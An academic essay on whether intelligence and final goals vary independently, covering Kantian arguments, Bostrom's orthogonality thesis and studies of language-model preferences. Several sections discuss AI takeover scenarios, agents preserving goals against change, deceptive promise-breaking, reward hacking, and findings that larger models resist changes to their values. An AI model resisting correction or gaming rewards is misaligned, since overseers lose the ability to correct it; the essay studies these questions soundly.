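Korsgaard imagines a man called Howard, who will die at fifty unless he has a course of injections now. He refuses because he has a horror of needles. If his end is whatever he most wants at the moment, then his end is to avoid needles, and refusing is a perfect means to it. By this standard, nobody could ever fail to take the means to his ends. But a rule that nobody can break only describes what people do, not what they ought to do. We can say that Howard has made a mistake only if living longer is still his end even while his fear is stronger. Korsgaard thinks it is still his end because he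 has committed himself to it, and a commitment is more than a strong desire.

Giving Howard a further desire to take the means to his ends would not help, because he would need the same rule to get from that desire to an action. Lewis Carroll told a similar story about a tortoise who accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion. If we add the premise that anyone who accepts these premises must accept the conclusion, the tortoise can accept that too and still not draw the conclusion. Dreier, though sympathetic to Hume, agrees that the authority of the means-end rule can't depend on a desire to follow it.

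Korsgaard went further. She thought that a person can stay committed to an end when his desires change only if he thinks there is a reason to pursue it, so there must be norms for choosing ends as well as means. Humeans reject this step. They can accept one norm that doesn't come from desire, which is that an agent should either take the necessary means to its end or give up the end. Howard breaks this norm if he refuses the injections but still intends to live to eighty. He satisfies it if he has the injections, or if he decides that fifty years is long enough. Kant's poisoner also satisfies it when he measures the dose correctly.

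### Gewirth on rights

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive other people's rights from what any agent must accept about himself. The argument is in the first person throughout:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good, at least for me.
3. I can't achieve purposes in general without freedom and a basic level of well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
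4. So I must hold that I have a right to them. If I denied this, I would be accepting that other people may take them away, and I can't accept that about something I must have.
5. My ground for claiming the right is only that I am an agent with purposes.
6. So I must grant the same right to every other agent with purposes.

If this argument works, the supposedly coherent Caligula is inconsistent, because whenever he tortures someone, he claims a right for himself on grounds that apply equally to his victim.

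Most critics attack step 4. Caligula needs his freedom and will fight to keep it, but he need not think that anyone has a duty to leave him alone. He can deny that others have this duty without approving of their interference. A chess player can't win if she loses her king, so she must protect it, but she doesn't conclude that her opponent ought not to attack it. When she sees that her opponent's king is just as important to him, she isn't committed to sparing it. Caligula can reason the same way. When he generalises, he concludes only what he already knew, that every agent must regard its own freedom as necessary.

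Gewirth's defenders can answer that Caligula will want to *demand* that others leave him alone, and that a demand is more than a wish. This may be true of most people, who resent injuries as well as disliking them. But a threat would serve Caligula's purposes just as well, and he can make one without claiming any right.

### Is there anything that every agent must aim at?

Constitutivism is the view that being an agent commits one to certain aims. If it is true, these aims set a standard for every agent, whatever that agent happens to want. Constitutivists usually compare agency to playing a game. Someone who moves chess pieces with no interest in winning, drawing or even following the rules isn't playing chess at all, so anyone who is playing has an aim by which we can judge her moves.

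Korsgaard compares an action to a house. A house that lets in the rain is defective by a standard that comes from what a house is. In her view, the function of action is to unify the person who acts, so that what he does is his own doing and not just the result of competing impulses. She thinks that only someone who acts on principles he could will as universal laws, as Kant required, can fully achieve this. The step from unity to Kant's law is contested. A man who follows every passing impulse may be too scattered for his actions to count as his own, but Caligula has subordinated everything to one project and seems more unified than most decent people, who are torn between their families and their work.

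David Velleman proposes a more modest aim. He thinks action aims at being intelligible to the agent, as belief aims at truth. He imagines someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't remember what he is doing there, and who stops until he remembers. Velleman takes this as a sign that we aim to understand what we are doing, and so tend to do what makes sense to us given our desires, habits and ideas of ourselves. He thinks this aim favours morality only indirectly, because people who live together find it easier to make sense of themselves if they develop shared and mutually acceptable ways of living. The aim gives Caligula no reason to change his goals, since he knows precisely what he is doing and why.

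Constitutivists therefore have to choose between an aim that rules out very few goals and one that probably not every agent has. Enoch's objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) would apply even if they found an aim that avoided both problems. Suppose that nothing counts as an agent unless it aims to unify itself. A creature without this aim could accept that it is a "shmagent", which is otherwise just like an agent, and that it performs "shmactions" rather than actions, but ask why it should care. The rules of chess give someone a reason to protect her king only if she has a reason to play chess. Similarly, the standards of agency seem to give a creature a reason to meet them only if it has a reason to be an agent.

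Constitutivists reply that nobody can step outside agency the way a chess player can leave the game and consider whether it is worth playing. Velleman and Luca Ferrero argue that someone who considers whether to be an agent is already weighing reasons and making up her mind, which is what agents do. Even suicide, which ends a person's agency, is an action. If the shmagent's question is a request for reasons, then whoever asks it is already an agent.

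Enoch answered that being unable to escape a standard doesn't give anyone a reason to meet it. If you woke up in a room where every movement you made counted as a chess move, you couldn't stop playing or escape the rules, but you could still wonder whether losing mattered. This seems right. The reply from inescapability is also weak because it applies only to a creature that asks for a justification. A shmagent could pursue its plans without asking for one. If it predicts what will happen, compares its options and picks the one that best serves its purposes, it will be as effective as any agent, and the constitutivist can object only to our calling it an agent.

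### Irrational or impossible?

Parfit and the Kantians might all be right that something is wrong with Caligula, but their arguments support different conclusions. If sound, some would show that a person with his goal is irrational, while others would show that no such agent could exist.

| Argument | If it is sound, an agent that doesn't comply is |
|---|---|
| Parfit on arbitrary concern | irrational, but possible |
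| Broome on required indifference | irrational, but possible |
| Nagel on prudence and altruism | failing to treat other times or people as real, but possible |
| Korsgaard on means and ends | irrational if it fails sometimes, not an agent if it always fails |
| Gewirth on rights | contradicting itself, but possible |
| Constitutivism | defective if it pursues the aim badly, not an agent if it lacks the aim |

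If Gewirth is right, Caligula contradicts himself, but that doesn't make an agent like him impossible. A contradiction can't be true, but people often believe contradictory things. Caligula could go on torturing people for years without noticing the contradiction, or notice it and not care.

Only constitutivism and the last step of Korsgaard's argument about means conclude that some kinds of agent are impossible. The step about means is more convincing. If something never did what it believed would achieve its supposed goal, and had no tendency to, we would have no grounds for saying it had that goal. So there are probably no agents that are completely incompetent at pursuing their goals. This limits how badly an agent can reason, but not what goals it can have.

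The impossibility that constitutivists describe depends partly on how they define "agent". If an agent must aim to act on universal laws, then Caligula is by definition not an agent. Bostrom's thesis about possible combinations of intelligence and goals could be restated for shmagents without losing anything of interest. To show more than this, a constitutivist would have to show that nothing could predict, plan and choose means well without the aim in question. Velleman's aim comes closest, because anyone who makes long plans needs to know what he will do next month and why. But he needs this knowledge whether he plans to spend the month torturing people or working in a refugee camp.

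## Can any level of intelligence be combined with any goal?

Someone planning to torture people may plan just as well as someone planning to help refugees. Bostrom extended this idea to every possible agent. His orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and final goals as two independent dimensions, so an agent of any intelligence could have more or less any final goal. A brilliant agent could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

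Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve one's ends. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers call an agent rational only if it also wants the right things. He thinks Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays is not a counterexample, because the man could be irrational and still plan perfectly.

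The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very unintelligent agent may not have enough memory for a complex goal. An agent also has a goal only if that goal guides its decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A snail, for example, could not have the goal of reforming the tax system. An intelligent agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

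In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less capable. He also excludes goals that are too complicated to use, since an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly pursue it intelligently. He defends the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any remaining goal. This is a claim about which agents could exist, and it doesn't imply that a single agent's goals and intelligence could change independently.

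### If Hume was wrong about motivation

The Humean theory of motivation would support Bostrom's thesis, because it implies that an agent could learn everything about what is good without acquiring a new desire. But he thinks the thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false, and he describes three ways this could happen.

An agent might have a desire strong enough to outweigh any motive its beliefs give it. Even if Caligula's belief that cruelty is wrong gave him some motive to stop, he might enjoy other people's suffering too much to stop. Hare would reject this, because he thought that people always act on their sincere moral judgements when they can. But most internalists claim only that such judgements motivate people to some extent.

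A highly intelligent agent might also never acquire the beliefs that supposedly motivate by themselves. It might know a great deal about chemistry and human psychology but have no opinion about what anyone ought to do. Bostrom similarly says that even if nobody could fully understand objective moral facts without being moved by them, an agent might be perfect at achieving its ends and still lack the ability to fully understand those facts.

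Finally, someone might build a system so unlike us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, so the dispute between Hume and his opponents would not apply to it. This suggestion comes close to assuming the thesis, since Bostrom has to add that the builders could give the system any goal they liked. The other two suggestions are more useful, because they describe possibilities that an opponent would have to rule out. But none of the three is a positive argument that intelligence can go with any goal.

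### Arguments for the thesis

Decision theory provides a simple argument for the thesis. The expected utility formula works the same way whatever the utilities are, so if an agent calculated what to do from a separate list of utilities, we could replace the list without changing the rest of the agent. Armstrong thinks the thesis would be trivially true of such agents, but he points out that people are not built this way and that artificial agents need not be either.

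Armstrong starts from AIXI, an imaginary agent that receives a reward signal and finds the best way to obtain more reward. It works equally well whatever the signal rewards, but no computer could carry out its calculations. To extend the argument to agents that could exist, Armstrong imagines a being with AIXI's unlimited resources that wants as many paperclips as possible. It could design the most effective paperclip maker that the laws of nature allow, and that machine could exist even though its designer could not.

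This argument shows less than Armstrong needs. There may well be a best possible paperclip maker, but if something about wanting only paperclips prevents an agent from being intelligent, the best one might not be very good. Armstrong replies that his opponents would have to believe that, for some goal, no training or evolution could ever produce an intelligent agent that had it, and that a human society with a million years and enormous resources would fail to build one. They would also have to believe that a rich society determined to achieve the goal would fail, if we count the society as the agent. This last example is persuasive, because a society devoted to making paperclips could make a great many of them even if most of its members cared only about their wages.

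Armstrong's best argument is about an *oracle*, a machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different actions. A man of ordinary ability who wants only to count sand could ask the oracle which of his plans would get the most sand counted, and follow its advice. Together, he and the oracle would be a highly intelligent sand counter. An opponent could say that any machine clever enough to be an oracle would have moral scruples and refuse to answer some questions. But it is hard to see why an accurate prediction about a drug should be available to Kant's physician and not to his poisoner.

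### Possible, possible anywhere or likely?

Bostrom claims only that the combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not that they would all be easy to build. His thesis doesn't imply that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice, though people often read it that way. Two things can vary independently in principle and still usually go together. For example, a tall man can weigh less than a short one, though tall people tend to be heavier.

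Even if a combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, an agent's surroundings might force it to change its goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) therefore distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. The weak version is that for nearly every combination of intelligence and goal, there is some environment in which an agent could have both. The strong version is that nearly every combination is possible in every environment.

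They argue against the strong version with examples from game theory. In one example (the numbers are added here), an artificial agent that cares only about paperclips needs Alice's help. Her help would gain it 10 paperclips, so it promises her a reward that would leave it with 3 fewer. But once she has helped, it would have more paperclips if it kept the reward. Alice realises this and refuses to help, so the agent gains nothing.

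Suppose Alice sees the agent change its goal so that it minds breaking a promise as much as losing 5 paperclips. After she helps, it will value paying her at 10 − 3 = 7 and cheating her at 10 − 5 = 5, so she can trust it to pay. It ends up with 7 paperclips instead of none. The change therefore serves the agent's original goal, although the agent now cares about keeping promises for its own sake.

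An agent far more powerful than all others would have no need to change its goal, while one with a few powerful neighbours would probably change it somewhat. Miller and colleagues think an agent that had many equally capable rivals and could barely survive would give up nearly all of its original goal. The surviving agents might then all want almost the same things.

This is a good argument against the strong version, but Miller and colleagues accept that it doesn't refute the weak version. It also gives no reason to expect the surviving agents to be kind. They quote the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's earlier suggestion that an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, to deter attackers. Alice's agent became more honest because she rewarded honesty, and different neighbours might have made it vindictive.

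| Reading | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment | Showing that intelligent agents could not have a wide range of goals anywhere |
| Strong | Nearly every combination is possible in every environment | An environment in which intelligent agents would give up most goals |
| By default | The ways intelligent agents actually arise do not favour some goals over others | A common way of producing intelligent agents that tends to give them certain goals |

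Hardly anyone defends the last reading. A reader commenting on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls the thesis obviously true in principle but obviously false in practice, because some combinations would be much easier to build than others. Bostrom himself thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cared only about the digits of pi than one that cared about human welfare.

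*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a more modest version of the claim, that making a system very intelligent doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This version is enough for most practical warnings. It could be true even if most intelligent agents were good, just as a tall man isn't guaranteed to be heavy even if most tall men are.

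### Two senses of "intelligence"

Writers who fear that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity often use the thesis as a premise. They argue that machines far more intelligent than people may one day escape our control, and that because any level of intelligence can go with any goal, such machines might have goals incompatible with our survival. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines may escape our control refers to general intelligence, the ability to outperform people in virtually every kind of thinking. Bostrom's thesis refers to instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion does not follow.

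Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general also has to decide which aims matter now, and may realise it is better to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think a machine would need the general's kind of intelligence to be a danger to humanity.

Suppose a machine's goal is to win at the board game Go. To threaten anyone, it must think about more than the board. It might realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of all this could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to say it can have the first kind of thought but not the second.

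Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that both premises can use the instrumental sense of "intelligence", since a machine that is extremely good at achieving its goals is dangerous enough. He agrees that such a machine could consider whether some things matter more than Go, but being able to consider a claim is different from accepting it. A more intelligent person is at least as able to consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely to believe it.

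Häggström then says that the Go machine would reject the claim that killing everyone has "negative utility", because the killings would not make it lose any games. But when we call killing everyone bad, we don't mean that it is bad for winning at Go, and a machine that understood people would know this. Häggström has a better reply later in the paper. The machine could agree that killing everyone would cause a great loss of happiness, or break the Ten Commandments, and still not care.

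Müller and Cannon also exaggerate Bostrom's claim when they write that, on his thesis, intelligence has no relation to the ability to reflect on goals. As Dung points out, the thesis allows that a superintelligence might have to be better than anyone else at answering the question "What ought I to do?" It could write excellent papers on ethics without being motivated to act on them. Müller and Cannon do consider the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation. They treat it as an extra assumption that would make Bostrom's thesis unnecessary, but an agent with excellent moral insight and bad goals is the kind of agent Bostrom thinks is possible. They are right, though, that he would need to defend this possibility.

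### Would an agent reconsider its goal?

A more direct objection is that people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly. Müller and Cannon think that someone brought up to care only about paperclips could do this, so we should expect that a more intelligent agent could too.

The usual view is that an intelligent agent would be able to change its final goal but would have no motive to. Suppose an agent that wants only paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. It will judge the change by its current goal, the number of paperclips, and it will normally make more of them if it keeps that goal. Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If he lost this desire, he might join the other side, so he has a reason to keep it. Bostrom calls this tendency to preserve goals *goal-content integrity* and expects to find it in agents with many different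 final goals.

Bostrom also lists four situations in which an agent might have a reason to change a final goal:

- Other agents can see its goals, so changing them would make it more trustworthy, as with Alice.
- Other agents care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them.
- One of its final goals is about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate.
- Part of its goal takes up a lot of memory and will probably never affect a decision.

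Häggström gives an extreme example of the second situation. A more powerful machine that cares about ecosystems captures the paperclip maker and can read its goal directly. The captor will build and preserve a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts its captor's goal, and will otherwise destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it can find. The paperclip maker works out that adopting the new goal will lead to more paperclips, so it agrees to stop caring about them.

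None of these cases involves an agent learning that its goal was not worth having. Even the agent that becomes compassionate already wanted to be. People seem to change more freely, and Dung offers two explanations. Our final goals might be biological drives, such as the drive for food, which we do not revise, or the goals of artificial agents might depend less on reasoning than ours do. The first explanation oversimplifies human life, because a hunger striker willing to die for a cause seems to want something besides food for its own sake.

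A better explanation is that people have many final goals and can use one to judge another. A man who loves both gambling and his children may decide he would be better off without his love of gambling, and avoid the friends he gambles with until it fades. An agent that cared only about paperclips would have no other goal by which to judge that one. The argument from goal preservation is therefore strongest for agents with a single clear goal and much weaker for agents whose goals are as mixed as ours.

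The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maker could not see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it switched goals for this reason, making paperclips was never its final goal, and it must have wanted to make them only until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such an agent can have a stable final goal. He could give the same reply whenever an agent changed its goal after reflection, so no example could count against it. Hume's followers made their view similarly hard to refute when they attributed every apparently passionless action to a calm passion.

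### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler raise a different objection to the argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. While the footballer wants his team to win, he can take the means to that end. Once he stops wanting it, winning is no longer his end, so he doesn't have to take the means to it. He doesn't seem to break the rule that an agent must take the means to its ends at any time. Korsgaard's patient Howard could likewise satisfy that rule if he stopped wanting to live past fifty.

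This seems right about a goal that fades, but less convincing if the agent chooses to give up its goal. Suppose the footballer swallows a pill at noon, knowing it will make him indifferent to his team at one o'clock. At noon he still wants the team to win, and he knows the pill makes this less likely. Unless the pill serves some other aim of his, he has chosen badly by the standard of what he wants at noon.

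Intelligent agents may therefore have a reason to resist changes to their goals that they foresee and can prevent, but instrumental rationality doesn't guarantee that their goals won't fade without their choosing it. This makes goals less stable than Bostrom suggests, but it doesn't make them better, since the footballer is as likely to end up wanting something trivial as something good.

### Moral truths that motivate

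The argument from goal preservation assumes that only an agent's existing goals can move it. Someone who thinks that moral beliefs motivate people by themselves will reject this assumption, and can argue as follows:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would know them.
3. Anyone who judges that an act is morally required is moved to do it.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would be moved to act morally.

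Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combination of views under which a superintelligence would have to act morally. He doubts that this combination is true, but he admits that his defence of Bostrom would fail if it were.

The premises have many supporters among philosophers. Dung reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, 65.35 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88 per cent towards anti-realism. They were more evenly divided on moral judgement internalism, with 41.18 per cent for it and 44.80 per cent for externalism. If the answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would be both realists and internalists. The real figure is probably lower, because Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists.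 The survey had no question about whether moral truths are knowable, but Dung says that few philosophers now doubt that they are.

Many internalists would also reject premise 3 in this form. Like Smith, they think a moral judgement motivates a person only if she meets some condition, such as being practically rational or psychologically normal. A superintelligence might not meet that condition. Others think the motive can be very weak. If so, the agent might judge that it ought to spare us, feel some inclination to do so, and still care more about paperclips.

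Dung accepts the strong form of internalism for the sake of argument and replies that it still doesn't support the conclusion. Strong internalists accept that a professor of ethics could say all the right things and not care. They deny only that the professor makes real moral judgements. Similarly, their view allows for a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. They would conclude only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

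An opponent could answer that such a machine would lack moral knowledge, which many people have, because it cannot know that killing is wrong without judging that it is. It would therefore be less than perfectly intelligent. This is a fair answer if intelligence includes knowing every truth. But the machine could still know which acts people condemn, what arguments they give, and how they will react if they discover its plans. If internalism is only a claim about what counts as a judgement, the machine could have everything else an intelligent agent might need and still be unmoved.

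The argument would be stronger if premise 3 were about causes. Perhaps nobody could fully appreciate what suffering is like without coming to want less of it, much as McDowell thought that a guest who feels no inclination to help doesn't see the situation as a kind person does. Dung's reply would not answer this claim about how minds work. But the claim needs more evidence than philosophers' intuitions about the word "wrong". Its supporters would also have to show that an agent without this appreciation would plan or predict less well, because otherwise Bostrom could accept it and keep his thesis.

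Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea of considering where an agent's goals might settle after it has had time to revise them. If Bostrom is right, they could settle almost anywhere, and if the Tall Order is true, only on what morality requires. Between these extremes, reflection might rule out many goals but leave a fairly large number, some good and others not. An agent's starting point would then partly determine where it ended up.

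### Values as a filter

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that an agent needs values to be intelligent at all, so separating the two is unrealistic. His argument does not depend on moral truths. In living things, values and intelligence evolved together. An animal that spits out a bitter berry doesn't have to learn from being poisoned, because the bitterness both predicts that the berry may be harmful and gives the animal a reason to avoid it.

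Heylighen connects this with the *frame problem*, the difficulty of working out what is relevant without examining everything. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. No computer could examine them all, and ordinary life offers far more possibilities than chess. Heylighen thinks living things cope because their values filter what they notice. A hungry animal notices food and signs of danger, and ignores most of the rest.

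This is a good reason to think that an intelligent agent needs *some* values, which Bostrom never denied. What is relevant depends on what the agent wants. A poisoner pays attention to where his victim keeps the sugar and ignores the colour of the curtains, while a decorator does the opposite. Each has the filter his own goal requires. A chess player also learns to dismiss most moves without examining them by learning which positions tend to lead to a win, and she doesn't need to care about anything besides chess to do this.

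Heylighen's stronger claim is that no agent could be flexible enough for the real world if a single goal determined everything it did. An agent trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and so on without end. People manage because they have many competing values, so fear can suddenly replace hunger when a twig cracks in the forest. He concludes that a superintelligent paperclip maker would have to be similarly flexible, and so could not be obsessed with paperclips.

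This is a serious problem for an agent that tries to calculate the best possible plan. But Caligula can be dangerous if he deals with obstacles better than the people who try to stop him, even if he doesn't foresee every one. He can also be afraid when a twig cracks, because he can't torture anyone if an assassin kills him. Many habits and fears can serve one goal as long as the agent gives them up when they stop serving it.

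It may be hard to build an agent that gives up subgoals when they stop serving their original purpose. Our ancestors evolved a liking for sweet things because it helped them find food and so have children, but people now enjoy sweets for their own sake and eat them even when they are bad for their health. If intelligent agents generally develop through shortcuts like this, they may end up with a mixture of values that nobody chose. Heylighen's argument therefore challenges the default reading more than the weak one. Bostrom would probably agree with much of it, since he also expects evolved creatures to care about food, injury and offspring. He denies only that an artificial mind would have to care about any of these things for their own sake.

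Heylighen also argues that the thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, because they learn human values and human knowledge from the same texts. Even if this is correct, it applies to only one way of producing intelligence and doesn't rule out others.

### How much follows from the definition?

Some objections to the thesis fail because Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at getting what one wants. By that definition, Caligula isn't unintelligent just because he wants something terrible. Bostrom could also accept, without giving up the thesis, that Caligula is irrational in Parfit's sense, or that he lacks a kind of moral understanding that doesn't help him get what he wants.

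But the definition doesn't imply that this skill can be combined with any goal. If we define strength as the ability to lift heavy things, the definition doesn't mention body weight, but nobody who weighs thirty kilograms can lift two hundred, because muscle has weight. Prediction and planning might likewise require something that only agents with certain goals could have. Bostrom's thesis is the substantive claim that they require no such thing, apart from the exceptions he and Armstrong allow.

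According to Dung, to refute the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, an opponent has to show that an agent must have particular final goals either to have certain abilities or to learn them. It is hard to believe that an agent needs particular final goals just to have an ability. Knowing how a drug works is equally useful to a physician and a poisoner, and neither seems to need the other's goal to know it.

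The claim about learning is harder to dismiss. An agent that had always wanted only to stare at a wall would have little reason to learn about anything else, and might never become intelligent. Railton makes a more ambitious claim of this kind when he suggests that moral learning and general learning depend on each other. Dung leaves open whether an agent could learn to solve a wide range of difficult problems whatever its goal. If it could not, we would have some reason to expect intelligent agents to have certain goals. But they might learn with one set of goals and acquire another later. Saver and Damasio's patient had learned in the ordinary way how to live sensibly, and he could still explain how to do so after an injury changed the way he lived.

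## Do the goals of AI systems vary independently of their capability?

Saver and Damasio could study a separation between what a man knew and how he lived only because he had been injured. With AI systems, researchers can change the training and test a system before and after, or compare systems of very different ability. Such studies can show whether capability, meaning how well a system performs many kinds of task, goes with particular goals under present training methods. They can't show that other combinations are impossible. Even if every capable system in use today cared about human welfare, someone might still build one that cared only about paperclips. However, a single capable system with a harmful goal would show that this combination is possible.

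### What counts as a goal?

It is unclear whether today's AI systems have goals. A large language model first learns to predict text, and its developer then usually trains it further to give answers that people approve of. If it writes "I want to help you", it may only be producing a likely sentence. Dung avoids the question of whether such a system really wants anything by using a deflationary notion of a goal, in which to say that a system has a goal is to describe a pattern in its behaviour. For example, a chess program has the goal of winning if it reliably chooses moves that lead to a win. But the same behaviour can fit many goals, as with the chess novice who might secretly want to lose.

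Researchers often ask language models which of two outcomes they prefer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) did this with seven recent models, using outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. For each model and topic, it derived a single ranking from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest, with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent. It then used these rankings in experiments on behaviour, and its subtitle reports "a utility-behavior gap". People's stated preferences can also be consistent without matching their behaviour, as when someone says in every survey that he would rather be fit than have a free evening but never exercises.

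### Training a system to pursue almost any reward

Dung's positive argument that goals and capability are independent comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. Engineers choose the reward function, which determines what earns reward, and Dung points out that they can train a system to maximise almost any such function very well. Even a large, highly sophisticated model can learn to pursue a goal as simple as a video game score. If the reward function determines the system's final goal, and its intelligence is its skill at collecting reward, then its goal and its intelligence are independent.

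Engineers have sometimes shown by accident that an AI system's goals can vary independently of its capability, when they rewarded something other than what they wanted. Some game-playing systems learned to collect points without playing the game as intended, for example by moving in circles indefinitely. Getting better at collecting points doesn't give such a system a reason to stop circling.

Dung cautions that the argument holds only if the reward is not too sparse. A system rewarded only for proving a famous theorem may never find a proof by chance, and so never learn anything. Dung also considers it an open question whether a wide variety of reward functions could teach a system to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. A system rewarded only for its video game score may have no opportunity to learn chemistry or how people think. If only a few kinds of reward can produce general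 ability, capability would place some limits on goals. The argument may also not apply to systems trained in other ways, since it is harder to say what their final goals would be.

Rewarding a system for an outcome also may not make that outcome its goal. Suppose engineers reward a robot for carrying parcels to a shelf that always stands at the north end of a warehouse. The robot would earn the same reward whether its goal was to reach the shelf or the north end, and nobody could tell which until someone moved the shelf. So even if engineers can reward whatever they like, they might not be able to give a system whichever goal they want. This doesn't make a capable system more likely to have good goals, since the robot's unintended goal is no better than the intended one.

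### Do larger models have similar preferences?

The best-known evidence that preferences change with capability comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 language models to choose between them two at a time. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

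They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Because a model doesn't always answer the same question the same way, they treated the utility of each outcome as varying around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

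These utilities fitted the answers of larger models better. Circular preferences were also rarer in larger models, and made up less than 1 per cent of the triples Mazeika and colleagues sampled from the largest ones. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

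More coherent preferences need not be better ones, as Gibbard's coherent Caligula shows. The preferences of more capable models also became more alike. This is evidence against the default reading of the orthogonality thesis, according to which the ways intelligent agents actually arise don't favour some goals over others, but it isn't evidence that the favoured goals are good. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring. But GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, seemed willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. That figure comes from curves fitted to many separate choices, and the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

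Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their values. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and larger models disliked these futures more when the original preference was strong. This result resembles Bostrom's prediction that intelligent agents will try to preserve their goals, although the researchers say the result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes.

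They suggest that the models' preferences converge because their developers trained them on much of the same text. If so, the convergence may have little to do with intelligence itself. Two students who use the same textbooks will probably give more similar answers as they learn more, but students who learned equally well from different books might not. Heylighen made a similar point about language models.

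It is also unclear whether the preferences belong to the model or depend on the context in which it is used. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing the deployment context could change how models ranked countries. If a model ranks outcomes differently in different jobs, its preferences in a single test are weak evidence of a stable final goal.

### Do larger models make more human moral judgements?

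Another way to look for a connection is to compare models' moral judgements with people's. The Moral Machine was an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about what a driverless car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. Researchers summarised the answers as nine numbers, each measuring how much one factor affected who was spared. For example, the number for age was about 0.5, which means that characters were about 50 percentage points more likely to be spared if they were young than if they were elderly.

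If *m*₁ to *m*₉ are a model's numbers and *h*₁ to *h*₉ are people's, the distance between them is

D = √((*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + (*m*₂ − *h*₂)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²)

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) compared the moral judgments of 52 models with those of people. Among models with publicly available parameter counts, larger ones tended to be closer to people, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. But newer versions were not consistently closer. For example, the distance of Google's smallest Gemma model rose from 1.1 to 1.2 and then to 2.0 over successive versions.

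In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) extended the comparison to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Distance from people was proportional to size raised to the power −0.10, so it was about 21 per cent smaller for a model ten times as large. Size explained half of the variation in distance.

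This association is real, but a model whose choices are closer to people's is not necessarily more moral. Participants in the experiment preferred to spare physically fit people and people of high social status. GPT-4 slightly preferred to spare overweight people, which made its choices less like theirs, though few moral philosophers would call this a mistake. The participants also came mostly from Western countries.

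A different test gave the opposite result. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked models from six companies to rate how wrong the behaviour in 116 short stories was, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. In one story, a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings, because they gave more weight to care, fairness and liberty, and less to loyalty and authority. Kirgis calls these results preliminary because the study used few questions and only one human sample.

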